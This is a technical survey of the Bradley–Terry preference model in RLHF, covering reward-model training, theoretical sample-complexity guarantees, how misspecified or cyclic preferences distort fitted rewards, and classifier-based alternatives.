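# The Bradley–Terry assumption in RLHF guarantees, and what happens when preferences violate it

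## The Bradley–Terry assumption in reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, today mostly large language models, on people's judgments of which of two outputs is better. Most RLHF theory uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn these judgments into numbers. Statisticians also use this model to rate chess players and wines. In the model, each output has a hidden score, and the difference between two scores determines how often people choose one output over the other. Theorems guaranteeing that enough comparisons will produce a well-trained system usually assume that preferences follow this model and that the learner can represent the true scores. Real preferences may not fit the model, and researchers disagree about how much of the theory still holds when they don't.

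### From comparisons to a trained model

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, takes the standard recipe from InstructGPT, which OpenAI published in 2022. Engineers start with a language model that has only learned to continue text and fine-tune it on roughly 10,000 example answers so that it responds to questions. Next they collect pairs of responses to the same prompt (InstructGPT used about 33,000 prompts) and ask annotators which response is better. They use these labels to train a second network, the reward model, to give any prompt and response a single score. In the last stage, the language model answers some 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model toward answers that score well.

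A label carries very little information. In an example from Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an annotator compares two responses to a question about who the president of South Africa is. One names Jacob Zuma, the other names Cyril Ramaphosa and warns that the information may be out of date, and the annotator prefers the second. The dataset records only that choice, without how much better the second response was or whether the correct name, the warning or the extra length decided it.

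The last stage does not simply chase the score. Writing π for the policy (the language model seen as a rule for choosing responses), π_ref for the fine-tuned model it started from, and r for the reward model, the usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\, r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

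The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the starting model's, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Without the penalty, the policy tends to find responses that the reward model overrates. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, give the exact solution: the best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. With β = 1, a score gap of 1 multiplies the odds between two responses by 2.7, and a gap of 2 multiplies them by 7.4, so the scores must be right in size as well as order. Direct preference optimization (DPO) rearranges the same equation to express the reward in terms of the policy. It can then fit the policy to the preference labels without a separate reward model, but it still uses the Bradley–Terry formula.

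### The formula, for pairs and for rankings

For a prompt x and responses A and B, the Bradley–Terry model states that

$$P(A \succ B \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)}+e^{r(x,B)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give 50%. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, so comparisons can only ever reveal differences.

Fitting the reward model means choosing r to make the observed labels as probable as possible. With y⁺ for the response the annotator chose and y⁻ for the other one, that amounts to minimizing the logistic loss

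$$\mathcal{L}(r)=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^{+})-r(x_i,y_i^{-})\big).$$

The loss on a pair is 0.31 if the reward model scores the chosen response 1 point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores the chosen response 1 point lower. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes minimizing this loss as the most common way to train a reward model.

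When annotators rank three or more responses, the usual extension is the Plackett–Luce model. It builds a ranking by repeated choice: pick the best response, remove it, pick the best of the rest, and so on. For a ranking of k responses, with y₁ first,

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\succ\dots\succ y_k\mid x)=\prod_{i=1}^{k}\frac{e^{r(x,y_i)}}{\sum_{j=i}^{k}e^{r(x,y_j)}}.$$

If A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, A comes first 67% of the time and B then beats C 73% of the time, so the ranking A, B, C has a probability of 49%.

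Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the pairwise model in 1952, unaware that Ernst Zermelo had used it for chess in 1928 (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023, *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*). R. Duncan Luce derived the same model in 1959 from an axiom about how people choose from a set. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought it into modern RLHF by fitting reward models to people's choices between one- or two-second clips of Atari games and simulated robots.

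### The product rule

Suppose A scores 1 more than B, and B scores 1 more than C. Under the Bradley–Terry model, annotators choose A over B 73% of the time, and B over C equally often. A scores 2 more than C, so the model predicts that annotators choose A over C σ(2) ≈ 88% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two directly.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, odds multiply along a chain of comparisons, or equivalently, log-odds add. If response A is preferred to B 73% of the time, and B to C 73% of the time, each preference has odds of about 2.72 to 1. Multiplying them gives odds of about 7.39 to 1 that A is preferred to C, or 88%. This product rule gives the model most of its statistical power. Ten responses to one prompt form 45 pairs, but a Bradley–Terry learner needs only nine score differences to determine all 45 probabilities.

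Conversely, the product rule implies the Bradley–Terry model, an argument that Hamilton and colleagues credit to I. J. Good in 1955. We can choose any response as a reference and score every other response by its log-odds against it. Because the product rule makes log-odds add along chains, the log-odds of A against B are then the difference of their scores, which is the Bradley–Terry formula. So, as long as no preference is completely certain, testing the product rule on every triple tests whether Bradley–Terry scores exist.

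### Five conditions in one assumption

Papers often assume in a single line that preferences follow Bradley–Terry with some reward r* in the reward class, the set of functions the learner can choose from. This assumption combines at least five conditions, which can fail separately.

One is that each response to a prompt has a score at all, a number that stays the same whichever response it meets.

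Another assumption concerns the link function, the curve that turns a score difference into a probability. The curve is logistic if annotators perceive each score with random error that follows a Gumbel distribution and choose whichever response's score looks higher. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) treats the logistic curve as one case of a general link. Gaussian errors give the older Thurstone model instead. Hamilton and colleagues note that the two models usually fit data almost equally well. For example, if A is preferred to B 73% of the time, and B to C 73% of the time, the logistic link predicts that A is preferred to C 88% of the time, and Thurstone's predicts 89%. The gap is larger for stronger preferences. If both rates are 90%, the odds that A is preferred to C are 81 to 1 under the logistic link and about 190 to 1 under Thurstone's, a difference that will affect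 a policy that exponentiates the reward.

The assumption also gives all annotators one score function. Pooled preferences can violate the model even if each annotator follows it exactly. For example, response A might be more accurate than B with the same tone, while B has a better tone than C with the same accuracy. If half the annotators care only about accuracy, half care only about tone, and each of these differences is a score gap of 4, then the pooled annotators choose A over B 74% of the time, and B over C equally often. The product rule predicts 89% for A over C, but the true figure is 98% because both groups prefer A to C by the full gap of 4.

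The formula also ignores which response came first on the screen, how the instructions worded the question, and what other responses the annotator saw. For choices from larger sets, the relevant condition is independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the odds of choosing A over B must not depend on the other options. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020) restates Luce's theorem that, if every option has some chance of being chosen, his axiom holds exactly when choice probabilities are proportional to exponentiated scores. It also shows that the axiom is equivalent to this independence of odds. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) questions whether a label always expresses a preference. Some labels come from stable preferences, some from weak preferences that the task helps to shape, and some from annotators who had no preference before they had to answer.

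The last condition is realizability, which requires the reward class to contain the score function that generated the preferences. This condition is about the learner, while the other four are about people. In a linear reward class, a common setting for theory, the reward is a weighted sum of features that the language model computes (4,096 for LLaMA 7B). Realizability then requires some set of 4,096 weights to reproduce the true scores, up to a constant. It can fail while Bradley–Terry holds exactly, for instance if every reward in the class depends only on length. Even a class that contains every possible function does not help if no score function generated people's preferences.

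*Mind the Gap* (2026) formalizes the separation with the minimizability gap, which is the lowest average loss that any single function in the class can reach, minus the average loss if one could pick the best function separately for each comparison. The paper proves that this gap is zero under the logistic loss, but the proof requires both that preferences follow Bradley–Terry and that the class contains the true reward.

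A preference model is misspecified when no choice of its parameters reproduces the true preference probabilities. A failure of any of the five conditions can cause this. Training still runs, because maximum likelihood returns the best-fitting reward even when the fit is poor, and the loss curve alone may not show the problem.

### How badly the model can fail

Three pairwise percentages are enough to show the different degrees to which the Bradley–Terry assumption can fail. The percentages below are hypothetical, and A, B and C are three responses to one prompt.

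| A over B | B over C | A over C | What can reproduce all three figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 73% | 88% | Bradley–Terry scores |
| 73% | 73% | 89% | Scores with Thurstone's link |
| 80% | 80% | 60% | No scores under any link, though the order A, B, C survives |
| 67% | 67% | 33% | No scores and no order |

The mildest failure is a wrong link function, where scores exist and have the right order but the curve that converts score gaps into preference probabilities is wrong. Christiano and colleagues deliberately departed slightly from pure Bradley–Terry in this way in the first well-known deep RLHF system. They assumed a 10% chance that an annotator answers at random, because people make mistakes even on easy comparisons. Their preference probabilities therefore stay between 5% and 95%. If A scores 1 point above B and B scores 1 point above C, the probability is 71% for A over B and for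 B over C, and 84% for A over C, where the product rule would require 85%.

The third row breaks the product rule in a way that no change of link can fix, although it contains no cycle. If the link rises with the score difference and treats the two responses symmetrically, the preference for A over C must be at least as strong as the preferences for A over B and B over C, because the score gap is larger. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) calls this condition strong stochastic transitivity. The third row violates it because the preference for A over C is only 60%, which is less than 80%. An annotator pool could produce such figures if A and C were hard to compare directly. A majority still prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, so a ranking exists (weak stochastic transitivity), but no set of scores accounts for the strengths of these preferences. Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues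 (2020), in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*, arrange these conditions in nested classes, with Bradley–Terry and Thurstone innermost, then all models with a link, then strong, moderate and weak transitivity, and finally no restriction.

The last degree of violation is a cycle, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Under any such link, the response a majority prefers must have the higher score, and no scores can put A above B, B above C, and C above A. A broken product rule, by itself, rules out only the logistic link. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) points out that cycles do not require confused annotators. Suppose one person ranks the responses A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Each ranking is consistent, but two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer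 C to A, as in the table's last row.

This ordering concerns the kind of violation, not its size. If three 51% preferences form a cycle, no set of scores can reproduce them, yet a model with three equal scores misses each by only one percentage point. The third row has no cycle, but Bradley–Terry fits it far worse. One measure of size is the sum of the log-odds around the loop from A to B to C and back to A, which is zero under Bradley–Terry. The sum is 0.12 for the 51% cycle and 2.4 for the third row. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) extends the idea to many items by splitting a table of comparisons into a part that score differences explain and a part that runs in loops. Even an accurate count of cycles in real data doesn't measure the size of that second part.

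### Four views of the problem

One view is that a single reward is adequate, because training can tolerate some error in the formula linking scores to preference probabilities as long as the scores rank responses well. *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) supports this view by showing that, for every strongly transitive model, ordering items by how often they win gives the underlying order, even if that formula is unknown.

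Some critics doubt that a reward exists because preferences can be cyclic, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. No reward function can represent such a cycle, so a reward model has no true reward to estimate. These critics propose learning pairwise preference probabilities directly and training a Nash policy, which no other policy beats more than half the time.

Others think the problem comes from mixing annotators, each of whom may well have consistent scores. In their view, a new link function or a pairwise model doesn't solve it, because one reward function still has to represent people who want different things.

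The remaining view is that Bradley–Terry is less likely to fail than the assumption that the reward class can fit the true scores, since a learner can miss those scores even when every annotator follows Bradley–Terry exactly. *Mind the Gap* takes this view. Its guarantees include an explicit term for what the class cannot fit, and they still apply when Bradley–Terry is false.

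## A standard guarantee and the step that needs the assumption

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved a guarantee whose pattern much of the later theory follows. The learner has only a fixed set of comparisons. The theorem first bounds how far the fitted reward can be from the true one, and then how much reward a cautious policy built on that fit can lose. The proof relies on the Bradley–Terry model at one step, which also shows what the learner ends up with when the model is wrong.

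### The reward and its estimate

The reward is linear, r_θ(x, y) = θ·φ(x, y), where φ(x, y) is the vector of d features that the language model computes and θ is the vector of their weights. The theorem assumes that φ is fixed and only θ is learned, whereas InstructGPT's training adjusts both. The feature vectors have length at most L and the weight vector has length at most W, so two scores can differ by at most 2LW.

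The theorem assumes that labels follow Bradley–Terry with reward r_θ\* for some weights θ\* within these limits, so it assumes both the preference model and realizability.

For comparison i, let z_i = φ(x_i, A_i) − φ(x_i, B_i) be the difference between the two responses' features, and let o_i be 1 if the annotator chose A_i and 0 otherwise. The score difference under weights θ is θ·z_i, and the maximum likelihood estimate θ̂ minimizes the logistic loss ℓ(θ).

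### The error bound

The bound measures error in a norm that depends on the data:

$$\Sigma_D=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n z_iz_i^{\top},\qquad \|v\|_{\Sigma_D}^2=v^{\top}\Sigma_D v=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (v\cdot z_i)^2 .$$

With v = θ̂ − θ\*, this is the mean squared error in the score differences of the pairs that annotators compared. An error in a direction that no pair tests counts for nothing. To make the matrix invertible, the theorem adds a small multiple λ of the identity matrix I. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

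$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma_D+\lambda I}\;\le\; c\,\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}+\lambda W^2},\qquad \gamma=\frac{1}{2+e^{2LW}+e^{-2LW}},$$

where c is a universal constant. (The lemma as printed has LW in the exponents, but its proof derives 2LW.)

The proof starts with the curvature of the loss. If the loss curves sharply, a small error in θ lowers the likelihood a lot, so the labels determine θ well. A pair with score difference t contributes curvature σ(t)σ(−t), which is 0.25 at t = 0 and shrinks as t grows. Raising the difference from 0 to 1 moves the preference from 50% to 73%, but raising it from 4 to 5 only moves it from 98.2% to 99.3%, and it takes many labels to tell the last two percentages apart. The constant γ is the curvature at the largest possible difference. Because 1/γ grows exponentially with the reward range, raising the largest possible difference from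 2 to 4 means the same bound needs about 35 times as many labels.

Next comes the slope of the loss at the true weights:

$$\nabla\ell(\theta^*)=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n V_i\,z_i,\qquad V_i=o_i-\sigma(\theta^*\cdot z_i).$$

V_i is the label minus the probability that the model gave it. The proof uses Bradley–Terry here to show that V_i averages to zero, which holds if annotators choose A_i with probability σ(θ\*·z_i). The slope is then an average of independent noise, and a standard concentration inequality bounds its squared size, in the norm of the inverse matrix (Σ_D + λI)⁻¹, by a constant times (d + log(1/δ))/n.

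The last step uses the slope and curvature of the loss to show that θ̂ is close to θ\*. Because θ̂ minimizes the loss, the loss there is no higher than at θ\*. The loss curves upward and is almost flat at θ\*, so it can only fall below its value at θ\* at nearby points. Dividing the size of the slope by the curvature bounds the distance between θ̂ and θ\*.

### From a reward to a policy

A reward estimate can be accurate on the compared pairs and still lead to a bad policy. Zhu and colleagues show that choosing the response with the highest estimated score can fail even if every assumption holds. In their example, four responses have true scores of −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1. All labels but one compare the first response with the second, and the remaining label compares the second with the third. The third is truly better than the second, but there is a 27% chance that the label favors the second.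 If it does, the learner overrates a feature that the first two responses share and is likely to pick one of them, although both are at least 1 point worse than the best response. The expected loss stays above 0.1 no matter how many labels are collected in this pattern.

Their remedy is a lower confidence estimate. Take the set Θ̂ of all weights that lie within the error bound of θ̂, and value each policy by the worst weights in that set:

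$$\hat J(\pi)=\min_{\theta\in\hat\Theta}\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\theta\cdot(\phi(x,\pi(x))-v)\big].$$

The vector v is a fixed reference point, needed because comparisons only reveal differences. The authors suggest the most common feature vector in the data. Let π̂ be the policy that maximizes Ĵ, and π\* the policy that always picks the response with the highest true reward. With probability at least 1 − δ,

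$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[r_{\theta^*}(x,\pi^*(x))-r_{\theta^*}(x,\hat\pi(x))\big]\le c\,\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}+\lambda W^2}\;\cdot\;\Big\|(\Sigma_D+\lambda I)^{-1/2}\,\mathbb{E}_x[\phi(x,\pi^*(x))-v]\Big\|_2 .$$

The last factor measures coverage. It is large if the best policy's responses differ from the reference point in directions that few comparisons test.

In the proof, π̂ has at least as high a pessimistic value as π\* because it maximizes that value. Its true value is at least its pessimistic value because θ\* lies in the confidence set. So π̂ can lose at most the difference between the true and pessimistic values of π\*, and the width of the confidence set limits that difference. Both the confidence set and the loss refer to θ\*. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, with bounded coverage, no method can beat the √(d/n) rate by more than a constant factor. They see their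 analysis as a reason for the KL penalty in practical RLHF, which likewise keeps the policy near responses that the data cover.

### A general reward class

For nonlinear rewards, such as neural networks, Zhu and colleagues' bound contains an error term that does not shrink with more labels. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) replaces the linear class with a general class 𝒢_r of bounded reward functions. These functions score whole trajectories, which for a language model are whole responses. Preferences can follow any increasing link function Φ that the learner knows. The full realizability assumption is "We have r\* ∈ 𝒢_r."

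Their algorithm keeps every reward in the class whose log-likelihood is within an allowance ζ of the maximum, and then picks the policy with the best worst case over that set. For any target policy π_tar, the result satisfies

$$J(\pi_{\mathrm{tar}})-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{c\;C_{\mathrm{cov}}^2\,\kappa^2\,\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}{n}} .$$

J is a policy's average true reward. 𝒩 is the bracketing number, which is how many narrow bands it takes to enclose every preference function in the class. For linear rewards, log 𝒩 grows in proportion to d, up to log factors. κ is one divided by the link's smallest slope across the possible reward differences. For the logistic link with rewards between 0 and r_max, κ equals 2 + exp(r_max) + exp(−r_max), so it grows exponentially with the reward range, as 1/γ does. For linear rewards under Bradley–Terry, the theorem gives the earlier sample size up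 to log factors.

The coverage coefficient C_cov compares a reward function's error on the target policy's responses with its error on the compared pairs, taking the worst case over the class. Zhan and colleagues prove that the comparisons must cover whole responses, not just each token choice separately. Suppose every response in the data ends in either "yes, no" or "no, yes". One reward function gives a point for each "yes" in the last two places, and another gives a point for each "no". Both give every response in the data a score of 1, so the labels are coin flips under either function and can't be used to tell them apart. But the best ending is "yes, yes" under the first function and "no, no" under the second.

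The proof needs both the link assumption and realizability to show that the confidence set contains the true reward, r\*. Under the link assumption, the labels come from r\*, so the ratio of any rival reward's likelihood to that of r\* averages 1. A rival's likelihood is therefore very unlikely to exceed that of r\* by a large factor, so the log-likelihood of r\* is very likely close enough to the maximum. Realizability then puts r\* in the confidence set.

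### Sharper bounds with the same assumptions

Both theorems need a number of labels proportional to 1/ε² to guarantee a loss of at most ε. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) reduces this to 1/ε for small ε by counting the KL penalty as part of the objective. Halving the permitted loss then doubles the number of labels rather than quadrupling it. The paper still assumes Bradley–Terry preferences and a class that contains the true reward, and its label counts still include a factor that grows exponentially with the reward range.

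Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, obtain the 1/ε rate without pessimism. The KL penalty keeps every candidate for the best policy within a fixed ratio of the starting model, so the learner can simply use its best estimate. But the constant is large. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a KL weight of β = 0.1, their Bradley–Terry theorem multiplies the number of labels by e²¹, about 1.3 billion. That theorem again assumes that the learner's class of reward functions contains the true reward. A second set of theorems drops Bradley–Terry and has the learner estimate the preference probability of each pair directly, but assumes that its class of preference functions contains the true one.

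*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) keeps a linear, realizable reward but uses no preference labels. The learner observes the true reward of each response, so the result does not depend on how annotators choose.

### What happens when the model is wrong

Let p_i be the true probability that annotators choose A_i over B_i. The expected slope of the loss at weights θ is

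$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(p_i-\sigma(\theta\cdot z_i)\big)\,z_i .$$

Under Bradley–Terry with a realizable reward, every term is zero at θ\*. If the model is wrong, some terms are nonzero at θ\*, and so is their sum unless they happen to cancel. More labels still shrink the random part of the slope but not the systematic part, so the estimate moves away from θ\* toward weights where the expected slope is zero.

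In their appendix, Zhu and colleagues write the loss with unlimited data as the entropy of the true preferences plus the KL divergence between the true preferences and the model's. Training cannot change the entropy, so maximum likelihood minimizes the divergence. If the model is correct, the true reward brings the divergence to zero. Otherwise, maximum likelihood finds the reward whose predicted probabilities have the smallest average divergence from the true ones, with each pair weighted by how often annotators compare it.

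A wrong link function produces the mildest form of the effect. Suppose annotators answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, but the learner fits plain Bradley–Terry. If A's true score is 3 points above B's, annotators choose A 90.7% of the time. As the number of labels grows, the fitted gap approaches 2.28 instead of 3. A policy with β = 1 would then multiply the odds of A over B by 9.8 instead of 20.

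Collecting more labels makes the confidence set misleading. After 1,000 comparisons of this pair, the labels are typically about 60 million times less probable under the true gap than under the fitted gap. For linear rewards, the allowance ζ grows only logarithmically with the number of labels, so with enough data the learner discards the true reward with high confidence. Zhan and colleagues' theorem would cover this case if the learner used the correct link.

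That example still has a true reward r\*. If preferences run in a cycle, no r\* exists, so the error θ̂ − θ\*, the optimal policy π\* and the loss that the theorem bounds are all undefined, and the theorem can't give even a weaker guarantee.

Zhu and colleagues' proof still works if the best-fitting weights replace θ\*. The individual terms V_i no longer average to zero, but the sum of V_i z_i still does, because those weights minimize the expected loss. Maximum likelihood therefore converges to those weights at the usual rate, and the cautious policy is still nearly optimal, but only as measured by the best-fitting reward. Later guarantees instead measure quality by a separate standard and add an explicit term for the misfit. The original theorem's usefulness under misspecification depends on which responses the best-fitting reward ranks highest.

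### The fit matches win totals

Consider one prompt with k responses and a learner that can give each response any score. Let w_ij be the share of comparisons that involve responses i and j, and p_ij the probability that annotators choose i over j. Setting the derivative of the expected loss with respect to r_i to zero gives

$$\sum_{j\neq i} w_{ij}\,\sigma(r_i-r_j)\;=\;\sum_{j\neq i} w_{ij}\,p_{ij}\qquad\text{for every response } i .$$

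The left side is the predicted share of comparisons that response i wins, and the right side is the actual share. The maximum likelihood fit therefore matches each response's total wins, but it can be badly wrong about individual pairs as long as the errors cancel out. The condition takes this form only with the logistic link, because other links weight some pairs' errors more than others. DPO minimizes the same loss, so the condition also holds for the reward implied by its policy if the policy class is flexible enough.

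If annotators compare all pairs equally often, the weights cancel, and the right side becomes k − 1 times the response's Borda score, its probability of beating a randomly drawn alternative. The left side is larger for a response with a higher r, because if r_i exceeds r_l, then i has a higher predicted win rate than l against every third response and a predicted win rate above one half against l. So the best-fitting reward ranks responses by Borda score, even if the preferences contain a cycle.

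InstructGPT's training comes close to this case. Annotators rank several responses to a prompt, and the loss counts every pair in the ranking once. Zhu and colleagues prove that this pairwise loss and the full Plackett–Luce likelihood both recover the true reward under the Plackett–Luce model, and that the full likelihood is asymptotically more efficient. When the model fails, the two methods can disagree. For example, if half the annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly, so the pairwise fit gives all three the same score. The Plackett–Luce fit scores B 0.35 points above the other two.

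### The same preferences, opposite rankings

Suppose annotators choose A over B 90% of the time, B over C 60% of the time, and C over A 60% of the time. These preferences form a cycle, but each response still has a Borda score: 0.65 for A, 0.50 for C and 0.35 for B. If annotators compare all pairs equally often, the fitted Bradley–Terry scores are about 0.42 for A, 0 for C and −0.42 for B.

Now suppose that annotators never compare A with B. The win totals then depend only on the other two pairs. Each of those has odds of 1.5 to 1, or a score gap of 0.41, so the scores are 0 for A, 0.41 for C and 0.81 for B, which reverses the order.

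| | True preference | Fit with all pairs compared equally | Fit with A and B never compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 90% | 70% | 31% |
| B over C | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| C over A | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Order of scores | none | A, C, B | B, C, A |

The fit with equal comparisons gets the majority wrong in two of the three pairs. Its expected loss is 0.65, compared with 0.56 for a model with the true probabilities. A developer who saw only the 0.65 could not tell this fit from a perfect fit to noisier annotators, because a correct model would have the same loss if every preference were about 64%. The second fit's error is even harder to detect. The fit matches both compared pairs exactly, because two comparisons among three responses form no loop in which the product rule could fail. It is wrong only on the pair that was not compared, A against B, where it predicts 31% and the true probability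 is 90%.

The reversal can happen even when annotators compare every pair. If they compare A with B a quarter as often as each of the other pairs, all three scores are equal. Above that rate the order is A, C, B, and below it the order is B, C, A.

Such imbalances arise naturally when a language model supplies the responses. If both responses in each pair are independent draws from one model, the first-order condition implies that the best-fitting reward ranks responses by how often they beat a fresh draw from that model. In the example, if the model produces C more than two-thirds of the time and A and B equally often, few pairs compare A with B, and the best-fitting reward ranks B first. If the model produces all three equally often, the reward ranks A first, although the annotators' preferences are the same.

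The policy can magnify the difference. If A and B start out equally likely and β = 0.1, a policy trained on the first reward in the table would produce A 98% of the time, while one trained on the second would produce B 98% of the time.

If Bradley–Terry holds and the reward is realizable, the true scores make each term of the first-order condition zero. They therefore solve it for any choice of pairs, and that choice affects only how fast the learner finds them. Algorithms that collect data in stages rely on this. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, gather one batch of comparisons from the starting model and a second from a partly trained policy, then fit one reward to both. If Bradley–Terry is false, the two batches can have different best-fitting rewards, and the final ranking then depends on how many labels each batch contributes.

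## The case for keeping a single reward

Fitting a Bradley–Terry model produces a ranking of responses even when preferences violate the model's assumptions. If annotators compare all pairs equally often, this ranking orders responses by Borda score. Defenders of the single reward argue that developers often need only a good ranking, so wrong preference probabilities do less harm than the theorems suggest.

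### Choosing a response needs only the order

In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N responses to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. The system returns the same response whether the scores are 2, 1 and 0 or 200, 1 and 0, although the two sets imply very different preference probabilities.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, build their argument on this fact. A learned reward r̂ has the right order if, for any two prompt-response pairs with different true rewards r,

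$$\big(\hat r(x_1,y_1)-\hat r(x_2,y_2)\big)\,\big(r(x_1,y_1)-r(x_2,y_2)\big)>0 .$$

Equivalently, the learned reward r̂ is a strictly increasing function of the true reward r. Nobody observes r, so order consistency is defined as the probability that the learned order agrees with an annotator's label.

Their theory assumes that annotators pick the truly better response with probability ξ(Δr), where Δr is the size of the true score gap and ξ rises with Δr but stays between 50% and 100%. The logistic and Thurstone links both fit. The assumption still gives every response a true score, so it excludes cycles and the earlier case of 80%, 80% and 60%.

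As long as ξ is above one half, most annotators get each pair right, so with unlimited labels the order that agrees with the labels most often is the true order. Sun and colleagues also prove a version for imperfect agreement. Suppose the learned order agrees with labels with probability at least 1 − δε, where ε < 3/20, and annotators' accuracy is at least ε + √(1 − 3ε + ε²) on all but a fraction κ of pairs. Then the learned order is correct for at least a fraction 1 − 4ε − κ − δ of pairs.

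This bound is weak. With ε = δ = 0.05, the learned order must agree with 99.75% of labels, and even then the theorem guarantees the right order for at most 75% of pairs. If 5% of labels are wrong, no learned order can agree with more than 95% of new labels, and even the best choice of ε and δ guarantees the right order for only 11% of pairs. Counting the possible errors directly gives a much stronger bound. The learned order can be wrong about a pair only if it disagrees with the label or the label is wrong, so if each happens for 5% of pairs, the learned order is right on at least 90%.

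*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also supports the argument. It ranks m responses by the fraction of comparisons each one wins. If labels follow the logistic link, then with probability at least 1 − 4/m, the top-ranked response in any subset has a true reward within a fixed margin of the highest in that subset.

The order argument can fail when comparisons are sparse, though, because the wrong link function can then rank a worse response above a better one. Suppose annotators follow Thurstone's model, with true scores of 0 for C, 1 for B, 2 for A and 1.9 for D. They compare only B with C, A with B, and D with C, and prefer the better response 84%, 84% and 97% of the time. Bradley–Terry converts those rates to score gaps of 1.67, 1.67 and 3.52. That puts A 3.34 above C and D 3.52 above C, so the fit ranks D first although A is better. A and D are nearly tied, so the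 mistake matters little here, but more labels on the same three pairs would not correct it.

### Classifiers in place of Bradley–Terry

If only the ranking of responses matters, a reward model can be trained without the Bradley–Terry loss. Sun and colleagues propose splitting each labeled pair into two examples, a winner and a loser. An ordinary classifier learns to predict from a single prompt and response whether that response won, and its log-odds serve as the reward. If pairs are drawn at random from the responses to a prompt, a sufficiently flexible classifier learns each response's probability of beating a random opponent, which is its Borda score. With unlimited data, it would therefore rank the responses as Bradley–Terry does, but with different gaps between scores.

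They compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless datasets, each with about 42,000 training prompts. The responses came from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without fine-tuning. Existing open-source reward models simulated the annotators, choosing the better response with probability σ(βΔr). Here β measures the annotators' accuracy, not the strength of the KL penalty. Raising β from 0.5 to 10 reduced the share of wrong labels from 38% to 5%. The number of labels ranged from 5,000 to 40,000.

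The learned rewards were small models that took Gemma 2B embeddings of the text as input. They were a three-layer network with the Bradley–Terry loss, the same kind of network used as a classifier, and a LightGBM decision-tree classifier. For each of about 2,300 test prompts per dataset, each learned reward selected its highest-scoring response out of 500, and the simulated annotator's own score measured the improvement.

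The classifiers generally did better than Bradley–Terry, except when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. Their performance also fell less as the share of wrong labels grew. At β = 1, the classifiers did better at every number of labels tested. The paper shows the size of these differences only in charts.

These results show that a reward model can work well without the Bradley–Terry loss. They provide little evidence about violations of Bradley–Terry, because the simulated labels follow it exactly, with βr as the reward. Best-of-500 also depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't show whether the gaps between them are the wrong size.

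Sun and colleagues also had the simulated annotators compare responses to different prompts. Two random responses to one prompt are often about equally good, which makes labels noisy. In their Gaussian example, if the responses' scores have a standard deviation of 1 and β = 1, only 67.5% of labels are correct. Responses to different prompts differ more in score on average, and reward models trained on these pairs selected better responses. The benefit was largest when the same-prompt pairs were the two middle-ranked responses out of ten. But the simulated annotators scored responses to all prompts on one scale, and a person may have no settled view on whether a good poem is better than a good explanation of tax law.

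### When the fit follows the majority

The order argument depends on there being a true order. When annotators disagree, it is less clear how the reward should rank the responses. A natural requirement is Condorcet consistency, which means that a response that a majority prefers to each alternative should get the highest score. A Borda ranking can fail this test. Suppose three of five annotators rank the responses A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by 60% to 40%, but B has the higher Borda score, 0.7 to A's 0.6, because everyone prefers B to C.

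Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that RLHF works well in practice despite such failures because developers usually collect only one label per pair of responses. They assume that exactly one annotator compares each pair, that different annotators may label different pairs, and that each response can receive any score. Under these assumptions, they prove that the fitted reward puts a Condorcet winner first and that, if the majority preferences form a ranking, the reward reproduces it (pairwise majority consistency).

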